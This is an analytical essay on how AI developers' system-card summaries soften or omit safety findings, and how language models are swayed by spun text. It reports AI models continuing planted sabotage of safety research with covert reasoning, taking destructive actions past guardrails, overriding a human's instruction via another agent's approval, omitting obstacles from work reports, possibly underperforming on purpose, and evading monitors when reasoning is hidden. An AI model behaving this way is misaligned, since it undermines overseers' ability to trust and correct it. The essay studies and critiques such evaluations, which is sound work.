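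The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report included an analysis of one of the slides by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of data. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the computer model the engineers used to predict damage, but a busy reader could take it to mean that the heat-resistant tiles had a safety margin. The foam's volume, listed at the bottom of the slide, was about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests, so the piece that hit the wing was about 640 times larger than the debris tested. Tufte also pointed out that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times without making clear whether the word referred to statistics, physical damage or danger. The board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it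 addresses a life-threatening situation".

The slide contained the crucial fact, but its layout and title made it easy to miss. Even so, a better slide might not have saved the crew. Managers had begun to treat the foam as a maintenance problem before they heard the engineers' results, and they did not pursue requests for photographs of the wing. The board blamed NASA's organization and culture as well as its methods of communication. It also found that the fatal damage was to a panel on the wing's front edge, whereas the slide was about tiles. Tufte and the board also judged the slide knowing how the flight had ended, which makes the warning at the bottom look more obvious than it was at the time.

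### Language models as readers

An official without time to read a 319-page system card can now have a language model summarize it, but spin in the card could affect the summary and therefore what the official learns. Yun and colleagues tested whether spin affects language models' output, using the 30 pairs of abstracts from SPIIN. They put the same five questions to 22 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several built for medicine, and compared the answers with those of SPIIN's clinicians.

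On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. All 22 models shifted more than the clinicians. When the researchers asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but even the models that detected spin well gave higher ratings to treatments in spun abstracts.

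The researchers then had every model rewrite the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old and used three of the models to rate the rewritten versions. Treatments still scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, depending on the rating model. This suggests that the spin survived the rewriting, but spin also influences the models that did the rating, and no people judged the results. The experiment doesn't show whether rewriting made the spin worse.

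When the researchers told the models to check for spin before judging the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Telling the models which abstracts contained spin reduced it to 1.94, and giving each model its own earlier verdict on whether an abstract contained spin reduced it to 2.59. In a second test, on 150 abstracts from other specialties, the effect of spin was smaller (1.99 points), perhaps because GPT-4o rather than a person had written the versions without spin. Giving the models their own verdicts did not reduce the effect in this test.

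Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the exact figures may not apply to the tools that officials use today. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports 95.8% accuracy for a language model that checked 60 reference abstracts for spin four times each. But the earlier results show that a model can detect spin when asked and still give a judgement influenced by it. The task also differs, because the models in the experiment saw only an abstract, whereas a model given a whole system card can compare the executive summary with the underlying results if asked.

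### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given regulators, legislators or company directors differently worded summaries of the same AI safety evaluation. Evidence on policymakers is scarce even in medicine, and none of the 35 studies in Akl's review of statistical formats included them. Predictions about these readers have to rely on studies of clinicians, students and patients.

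The medical results suggest that wording would shift regulators' and directors' judgements, probably by less if the summary gives the main results plainly. The size of the shift is much harder to predict. A regulator may know less about AI testing than SPIIN's clinicians knew about cancer trials, but more than most patients know about drug research. Participants in the medical experiments mostly judged whether a treatment would help, while readers of a safety summary judge a danger, and people may be more wary of being told that something is safe than of being told that a treatment works. The participants also read one short text alone and gave a rating, with no decision to make, whereas regulators and directors can question the people who wrote the summary and discuss it with colleagues before they act.

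## What happened to one worrying finding on its way to the executive summary?

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a full account of a worrying result by an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute. The account takes up about three pages of the alignment section. The card also contains Anthropic's own shorter versions, so readers can check what Anthropic left out at each stage.

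### What the institute found

The institute tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it as a research agent. It ran the same tests on three earlier models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, which had been Anthropic's most capable model.

When the institute gave Mythos 5 research work to do, the model never sabotaged it. The worrying result came from a prefilled test, in which each model had to continue a record where it appeared to have already begun undermining safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of the Opus models.

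The institute also looked for concealment in cases where the model carried on and the record included its reasoning. In 69% of these cases, Mythos 5's reasoning didn't match its output, which the institute counts as covert behaviour. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was therefore about as likely as Mythos Preview to hide what it was doing when it carried on, but it carried on far more often.

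A writer could accurately describe the rise in several ways. The rate was seven times as high as Mythos Preview's, or 12 percentage points higher. It was 14 times as high as either Opus model's, or 13 points higher. Changing the comparator doubles the ratio but adds only one point to the difference. The larger ratio is also imprecise, because a rounded figure of 1% could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. The true ratio could be as low as 9 or as high as 29.

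The passage gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and the institute doesn't explain whether "significantly higher" refers to a statistical test. If it had run each model only 50 times, 14% and 2% would mean seven runs and one run, a gap that chance could explain. The concealment figures suggest a much larger test. No fraction with a denominator below 19 rounds to 68%, so Mythos Preview must have carried on in at least 19 runs. If those were about 2% of its runs, it had at least 760 runs. With that many runs of each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 9 to 15 points. This estimate assumes that the 68% and 2% were calculated from simple counts of the same set of runs. The interval would also be too narrow if many runs started from the same few records.

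The institute called the increase "noteworthy" and gave three reasons. A model might face a similar situation in real work, for example if small misdeeds escalated or a user's intentions became clear only later. Misbehaviour might also spread from one copy of a model to another through the records they share. A model that readily continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in other settings, although the institute considers that link unclear.

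It also listed "substantial limitations". Such records may never appear in real use. All the models could tell the tests from real work when asked, so good behaviour in the tests might not carry over. The scenarios covered a limited range of research tasks and no other kind of misalignment. The institute was uncertain what the result implied for real use, but considered it a potentially useful signal.

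### How the card condensed it

Anthropic discusses the result in its update on alignment risk, near the front of the card. It says outside testing found Mythos 5 continuing such records "at higher rates than prior models". Because the model had not itself produced the earlier misbehaviour, Anthropic doesn't consider the result "actively dangerous". It also says it has seen similar results in prefilled tests of earlier models.

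The list of key findings at the start of the alignment section covers the result in about 50 words. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 will "more readily continue" records of misbehaviour, but adds that "we do not find it fully novel or actively dangerous". The list still includes the institute's name but omits the percentages, the concealment and the word "noteworthy".

The executive summary omits the finding. Its paragraph on alignment begins by calling Mythos 5 "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", a little weaker than Mythos Preview and better than every other earlier Claude model. In its launch post, Anthropic describes the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

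| Part of the card | Size of the rise | Mentions the prefilled record? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's account | 14%, against 2%, 1% and 1% | Yes | "noteworthy", with "substantial limitations" |
| Alignment risk update | "higher rates" | Yes | not "actively dangerous" |
| Key findings | "more readily" | Yes | not "fully novel or actively dangerous" |
| Executive summary | Not given | No | Finding absent; model "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" overall |

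The institute had argued that the rise was a warning sign of uncertain meaning. It never claimed that the result was "actively dangerous", which is what Anthropic denies. Anthropic's reasoning is sound but limited, since a prefilled test measures whether a model continues misbehaving rather than whether it starts. The phrase "not fully novel" also has some support. In Anthropic's own behavioural audit, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to prefilled misbehaviour as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, though more so than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The institute didn't test Sonnet 4.6, and none of the models it did test came close to 14%.

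Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5 gives some support to the institute's worry about spreading. In one case, an agent cited a supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although both had noted that a human had told them not to. Anthropic found this kind of overreach in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The case was minor, but it shows that one agent can pass bad permission to another without a tester planting a record.

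The phrase "roughly comparable" has a solid basis. In its audit, Anthropic ran each model through about 2,900 simulated sessions and scored it on several dozen kinds of behaviour, and Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar scores on most of them. But a broad comparison can be accurate and still hide a large rise in one behaviour. Someone who read only the executive summary would expect the institute's figures for the two models to be similar, when one was 14 times the other.

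The selection was therefore unfair on this point, because the missing result would change how a reader compares the two models. It might hardly change the reader's view of the overall danger, given how little the institute was willing to infer.

Lack of space is a weak excuse, because Anthropic could have reported the finding in about 30 words: "When given a record in which it had already begun sabotaging safety research, Mythos 5 continued 14% of the time, against 1–2% for earlier models. It never sabotaged safety research unprompted." The executive summary uses nearly as many words to describe the model's preferences, including its liking for creative and narrative tasks.

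### Two other results and their summary lines

Anthropic also tested for destructive actions, such as deleting files or altering live databases without permission. It took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had acted destructively, and cut each one off just before that point. Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 then continued the sessions for up to eight steps in a simulated environment, and another Claude model scored what they did. In this test, unlike the institute's, any destructive behavior started with the model being tested.

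Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, such as changing shared databases rather than local code, and it bypassed safety guardrails more often than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic calls this "an apparent regression in this domain" and reports that the differences are statistically significant. Still, Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions, even though it had chosen the starting points to provoke trouble.

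The key findings describe the rate as "somewhat higher" than Opus 4.8's. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes only that Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". "Still" suggests that an old problem persists, but the test found that it had grown worse since Opus 4.8.

The same sentence then overstates how alarming the finding is. It says that analyses of the model's internal activity indicate "that it is aware that these actions are transgressive", but the key findings limit this to "some cases". Without that limit, a reader could conclude that the model knows it is doing wrong whenever it does something destructive, which is more than Anthropic found.

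The executive summary accurately describes the prompt injection tests it mentions but omits the one with the worst result. Prompt injection means hiding instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or file. The summary says Mythos 5 "performs broadly comparably" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting these attacks. It places Mythos 5 between those two models on coding and computer-use tests, and says it achieved the best result yet on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company.

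| Successful attacks | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In the executive summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Coding | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% | Yes |
| Computer use | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% | Yes |
| Web browsing | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |

The last three rows give the share of individual attempts that succeeded with Anthropic's extra safeguards on and the models using extended reasoning. In the browsing test, at least one attack succeeded in 25 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5, compared with 8 against Mythos Preview and 5 against Opus 4.8. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

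Anthropic responded by building new safeguards, which stopped every browsing attack on Mythos 5 in the test. When it published the card, it was still planning to deploy them. The omission would matter to a company that let the model browse the web on release day, but little to someone deciding whether to use the product after the update.

The phrase "coding and computer-use safety tests" is also ambiguous, because the card includes a second coding test, which measures how often the model refuses malicious requests from its own user. Mythos 5 did worse on that test than the two earlier models, refusing about 90% of the requests while they refused about 95%.

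### Simula's criticism and its own summary

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organization, analysed the card while Anthropic had both models suspended. Michael Riegler led the work, which compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents selected findings on the web.

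It points to three regressions, in sabotage of safety research, resistance to prompt injection and the handling of self-harm risks. The researchers see these as the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They write that the card reports the regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

The criticism fits the sabotage result best, because the executive summary omits it. It partly fits the prompt injection result, because of the browsing test. It is less convincing for self-harm, because the executive summary reports "some regressions" in the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm, though this follows an opening sentence that describes the model as generally similar to its predecessors.

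Simula's web page makes the same mistake it criticizes, but in the opposite direction. It says Mythos 5 is "about seven times more likely" than older versions to compromise safety research. It doesn't mention that the misbehaviour had been planted in the record beforehand, or that Mythos 5 never committed sabotage unprompted in the institute's tests of ordinary research work. A reader would naturally conclude that the model sabotages such work seven times as often as its predecessors.

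The page then says that compromising safety research means working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour, but the institute had tested whether the model would sabotage research it was carrying out for a developer. The "seven times" figure is also correct only for Mythos Preview and understates the gap with the two Opus models.

Simula calls Mythos 5 and its safeguards "less effective" against prompt injection but doesn't say what it is comparing them with. They were less effective than Mythos Preview on three of the four tests in the table above, and less effective than Opus 4.8 on one.

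These slips show how easily a condition gets lost when someone condenses a long document, whichever way the writer leans, but they don't refute the criticism of Anthropic. Simula is fairer to the company than its harshest line suggests. It found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that leaked into training data.

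### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic printed the institute's conclusions at length, including the word "noteworthy" and the reasons for using it. Critics could identify the omission because the company had published the evidence in the same document.

The executive summary also contains plenty of bad news. Besides the self-harm regressions, it mentions room for improvement on child safety, reasoning that is harder to interpret than earlier models', and "significant" rates of reasoning about being tested or graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. Anthropic admits that placing Mythos 5 below the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That admission, on the summary's first page, concerns a graver and more immediate danger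 than the prefilled test does.

Anthropic left out favourable findings on alignment as well as unfavourable ones. The paragraph in the executive summary covers about six of the 13 main points in the key findings list. The omitted points include the model's willingness to cooperate with some misuse and the prefilled result, but also two favourable findings: Mythos 5 refuses fewer legitimate requests than any other recent Claude model, and it rarely does anything concerning entirely on its own initiative.

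The treatment of outside testers is harder to defend. The executive summary names Gray Swan and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and cites both in support of reassuring statements. It describes METR's findings as "consistent with" Anthropic's view that the model can't yet automate AI research. METR was more guarded. Its tests could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

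The executive summary leaves out the UK institute's finding and the partial regression that Andon Labs reported in its simulated vending business. Four testers are too few to establish a pattern, however, and the summary also leaves out a favourable result from the institute, which found that Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of the earlier models. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model check the draft alignment section for fairness, but not the executive summary.

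### The risk rating that changed later

In June, the card's executive summary and body gave different ratings of the overall risk from misalignment. In the body, Anthropic rated the risk of its models causing significant harm through misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In the summary, it wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", which is more worrying than "very low". The card doesn't explain the difference.

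Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that on 14 August, Anthropic published a new risk report that raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Someone who had read only the executive summary in June would have thought the rating was already "low" and seen no change.

In the executive summary of its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it now rates the risk "as low rather than very low" because of its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures that Claude models had acted without authorization on real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It does not give the prefilled test as the reason.

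The new rating does not prove that the institute's June warning was right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to two flaws in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second flaw closely resembles the "reckless or destructive actions" that the June summary mentioned. The incidents therefore support a warning that the executive summary included in softened form more than they support the one it left out.

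Anthropic presented the higher rating as a precaution. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the August report as finding the risk "very low based on these claims" but rating it "low due to increased uncertainty". thezvi agrees with the higher rating but objects that it already followed from Anthropic's own argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the supporting claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "is low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, so if both ratings use the same scale, it was never "very low".

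The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists a second rating that worsened in August, for known chemical and biological weapons. This one had a different cause, an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had discovered in its filters. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered the gap the most serious disclosure in the report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report.

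The alignment summary in the September card is more than twice as long as the one in June. It begins by calling Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in the meantime, and gives a rate for the most worrying behaviour that monitoring had caught. But the card has no section from the UK institute, and so no new figure from it to compare with the 14%. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

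## Which wordings make results look better than they are, and how common are they?

The executive summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the model "roughly comparable" to its predecessor, although one kind of misbehaviour had risen sharply. Other system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contain similar wording. Most of these phrases are fair in some places and misleading in others, so readers have to check the result each phrase describes to tell whether it is spin.

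### "Comparable to" and "on par with"

A comparison can mislead when the writer picks a convenient comparator. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found an example in Google's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google compared the model's chemistry and biology test scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

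They disclose a weakness in their own chart. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. The easier format makes the model look more capable, and so makes the result look more alarming.

A comparison can also mislead when the test can't show a difference. In OpenAI's report on o3, a model from April 2025, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier format of the virology test. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the harder format, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, so the equal scores did not mean equal ability. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI wrote the report, so OpenAI's choice doesn't look like an attempt to hide progress.

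Calling two results "comparable" is fair when the data rule out a difference that would matter. Anthropic (2026), in the short summaries of test results on its Transparency Hub website, describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to hijack models that were operating a computer. The attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5 against Opus 5. Anthropic calls the two rates comparable and explains that the difference can't be told apart from noise. If the attempts were independent, the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Anthropic could instead have written that it had cut successful attacks by 60%.

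Small differences can add up to a large one. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but close to it. On 1 September, it reported "modest gains" for Mythos 5.1 on the automated tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its executive summary for Opus 5.5 that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. Someone who reads only the latest summary learns that little has changed since the previous model, but not how close Mythos 5 already was to the threshold. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "biocreep". If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, quality can decline over several generations without any drug failing its comparison.

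Besides comparing Opus 5.5 with the previous model, Anthropic had experts test it. They found that it still struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that non-specialists missed. These findings are direct evidence about the threshold, and a reader who sees "similar to the previous model" should look for similar evidence.

### "No evidence of"

How much readers can conclude from this phrase depends on how hard the testers looked. If testers try something *n* times and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 5% after 60 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. It applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers made.

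In the cybersecurity paragraph of its Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak," without saying how many people searched or for how long. The length of the search matters because the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more powerful over about two days of work. "Critical-severity" also doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. The sentence is still better than a claim that no such jailbreak exists, since it reports what the testers found.

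Meta gave readers even less detail in its statement on chemical, biological and similar weapons for Llama 3.1: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes this statement and describes it as vague. Without a description of Meta's test, outsiders can't tell whether it could have detected such an uplift.

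Wording such as "no evidence of" is most misleading when a writer draws further conclusions from it. In the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it has "not seen evidence of" the model hiding secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the risk of the model evading its monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". That inference holds only if OpenAI would have noticed hidden reasoning. But in the same paragraph, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Both changes could make hidden reasoning harder to find. OpenAI does hedge its conclusion with "may largely", though a hurried reader could miss it.

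Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A summary would be more informative if it repeated that caution wherever it reports "no evidence of" a problem.

### Averages that hide a regression

Suppose a developer scores a new model on ten categories of harmful request. If nine scores rise by 1 point and the tenth falls by 8, the average rises by 0.1 points. A summary that calls the model "slightly safer overall" would be true, but it would mislead anyone who cares about the tenth category.

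OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.5 that the model "performs on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking". The next sentence, "For most categories, regressions are not statistically significant", implies that the regression was significant in at least one category. OpenAI doesn't name the category in the text, so readers have to look for it in the table above. GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 on extremism, while the other three models in the table scored 1.000.

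Anthropic handled a similar problem better in its Transparency Hub entry for Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. In a prompt injection test, attackers had a 7.1% chance overall of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 0.2% for coding and 4.0% for tool use, but 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports all four figures and points out where most of the vulnerability lies. It also recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser use, for which the 24.4% figure is probably more relevant than the 7.1%.

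The Opus 5.5 summary likewise gives a general verdict and then exceptions. Anthropic calls the model's performance on its standard safety tests "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5. It then reports slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly about illegal drugs, and regressions in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The paragraph doesn't give the size of any of these changes, so readers can't tell from it how serious they are.

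OpenAI's November safety overview for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol gives the general finding and the exception in one sentence. According to the third of its seven points, reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations" but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The exception is hard to miss, but the wording is mild. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on what appears to be the same behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception", a term that, unlike "omit", could not describe an oversight.

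In the fifth point, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which also makes the similar scores in the third point less reassuring. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so that similar scores mean developers "are losing ground". That may be too strong, but readers need both points to interpret "similarly".

### Results with the safeguards on

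A model may give no help with a chemical weapon because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share what it knows. These look the same in a test with the safeguards switched on, but the difference matters greatly if someone breaks the safeguards or steals the model.

Bowen and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI argue that developers should report results both before and after safeguards. They demonstrated the point on four models that developers have since replaced. They first measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, then turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

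| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

The knowledge scores don't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the refusal scores don't distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the harmless questions measure dangerous ability only indirectly.

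At the time, OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with safeguards on and for versions that rarely refused. Anthropic had reported results only for versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on.

In a more recent example, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. Anthropic writes in its Transparency Hub entry for Opus 5.5 that the model was "almost always detected when monitors could read its reasoning". Leading with that result is reasonable because, as Anthropic explains, its real monitors can read the reasoning. But when the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5, so much of the reassurance depends on the model's written reasoning staying readable and honest. Anthropic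 gives the 49% figure in its entry for Haiku 5.5 but not in its entry for Opus 5.5.

Reporting results with safeguards on is fair when the claim is about the product people will use and the writer states that the safeguards were on. OpenAI tested how Astra responds to teenagers on subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm, and states that its protections for under-18s were in place. The scores therefore don't cover a 15-year-old whom the system misclassifies as an adult. Ideally, a developer publishes results both with and without safeguards, as Anthropic did for the computer-hijacking test of Fable 5.1, where the success rate was 0.07% with or without extra safeguards.

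### Verdicts firmer than their evidence

A threshold determination reduces uneven evidence to a yes or a no. Readers may therefore take the verdict to be as certain as a measurement.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its research staff. As in June, it cited METR's testing in support, writing in the executive summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) was again more guarded, calling its evaluation preliminary and writing that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. METR drafted its text for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version.

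"Consistent with" is defensible because METR studied a closely related question, whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. But many findings are consistent with a verdict without strongly supporting it, and a director could easily read the sentence as outside confirmation that the model is below the threshold. Readers can better judge the support if they know whether the outside tester set out to check the verdict and whether its tests could have contradicted it.

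Anthropic gives better support for the same verdict elsewhere. On a test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%, though the Transparency Hub entry doesn't explain how or when it chose that figure. Still, readers can compare the score with that figure and object if Anthropic later changes it.

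A developer can also admit uncertainty. Anthropic writes in its entry for Fable 5.1 that, for known chemical and biological weapons, it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any ...". It treats the model as if it had passed the threshold. This wording separates what the company believes from what it does as a precaution, and a summary that shortened it to "the model meets the threshold" would overstate the danger.

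OpenAI's verdicts for GPT-6.2 are firm and cautious. It determined that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and that Astra is the first model it has released outside the company to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting this last point. He also notes that scores on the tests for "High" biological capability fell slightly, and worries that the model may be underperforming on purpose, in which case the lower scores would not be reassuring.

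### Tests discounted after a bad result

GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate in the same table as its extremism result, while two of the three other models scored above 0.92. OpenAI marked the score with an asterisk and wrote in a footnote that, "upon investigation", it had traced the low result to the model complying with requests to translate text containing disallowed material. OpenAI said such requests "do not in fact violate our policies".

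The explanation is plausible. A moderator may need a translation of a hateful post, and a model that provides one isn't promoting hatred. The concern is which results a company investigates. A developer might have 40 tests, of which four contain errors that make the model look worse and four contain errors that make it look better. If the staff look for errors only when a score disappoints them, they will tend to remove the first four and leave the rest. The overall results will then be too favourable, even though every correction was right.

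A company can avoid this by checking surprisingly good results as thoroughly as bad ones. If a question turns out to be faulty, the company can remove it for every model and publish the scores before and after. OpenAI left the low score in the table, but the footnote has no corrected score and no explanation of why two earlier models did better. Those models may have scored higher because they refused legitimate requests to translate.

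Alarming results deserve as much scrutiny as reassuring ones. A critic who looks for flaws only in the reassuring results will overstate the risks.

### Bad news far from the headline

Some of the least flattering sentences in recent summaries are also the clearest. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that the model, working as an agent, helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested but "refused malicious requests at the lowest rate". The two results belong together because a model that agrees more readily will probably accept more malicious requests as well as more legitimate ones.

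The Transparency Hub reports refusal rates for coding tasks. Anthropic gave each model 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware, ten times each. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. Treating the 610 runs of each model as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat only 61 different requests. Opus 5.5's rate is also "lowest" only if the comparison leaves out Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model that refused 66.6% of the time.

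The Hub's entry for Opus 5.5 omits the 81.0%. Like the 49% for hidden tasks, that figure appears instead in the entry for Haiku 5.5, where it makes the smaller model look better. Anthropic warns that each entry covers only selected evaluations and refers readers to the full card. The placement also has an easy innocent explanation, since each entry covers a different selection of topics. It still has the effect that medical coders count as spin, because a reader of the Opus 5.5 entry sees the favourable half of the monitoring result and nothing about the lower refusal rate.

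A claim can look stronger when its caveat appears further down the same page. The third point of the GPT-6 Astra overview says that the model is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The fifth point says that Astra has become harder to monitor. The number of flags could therefore have fallen because the model behaves better or because the monitor sees less. OpenAI argues that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That answer is reasonable, but it appears two points after the claim it supports.

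The simplest remedy is to put the qualification in the same sentence as the claim it qualifies. Anthropic did this in its June summary for Sonnet 5, writing that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

### What the audits have counted

Several groups have systematically reviewed developers' safety reports, but they have mostly counted missing information. Spin is a separate fault, since a report that documents everything can still have a misleading first page. The two are connected, though, because readers can't check a claim against results that a developer hasn't published.

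The most detailed audit is the one by Reed and colleagues, published in October 2025. They compared the chemical and biological sections of three reports with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and other researchers had proposed that year. STREAM is a checklist of 28 questions. Some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and tests graded by a model, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They cover:

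- what threat the test relates to, and which results would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability;
- how the developer built and graded the test;
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how it drew out the model's abilities;
- the scores, the uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how humans, or another suitable comparator, performed;
- how the developer reached its overall conclusion, and what would have changed its mind.

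For each question, three analysts decided whether the report satisfied it fully, partly or not at all. Two of them assessed most of the tests separately, then settled disagreements with the third. The analysts sent their findings to the companies for comment.

| Report | Test | Questions at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
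| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Even the best-documented tests therefore satisfied only about half of the applicable questions. Judging each question by whichever of the three reports handled it best raises the total to 16 of 23, but only eight of those were fully satisfied. The companies left out different things. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

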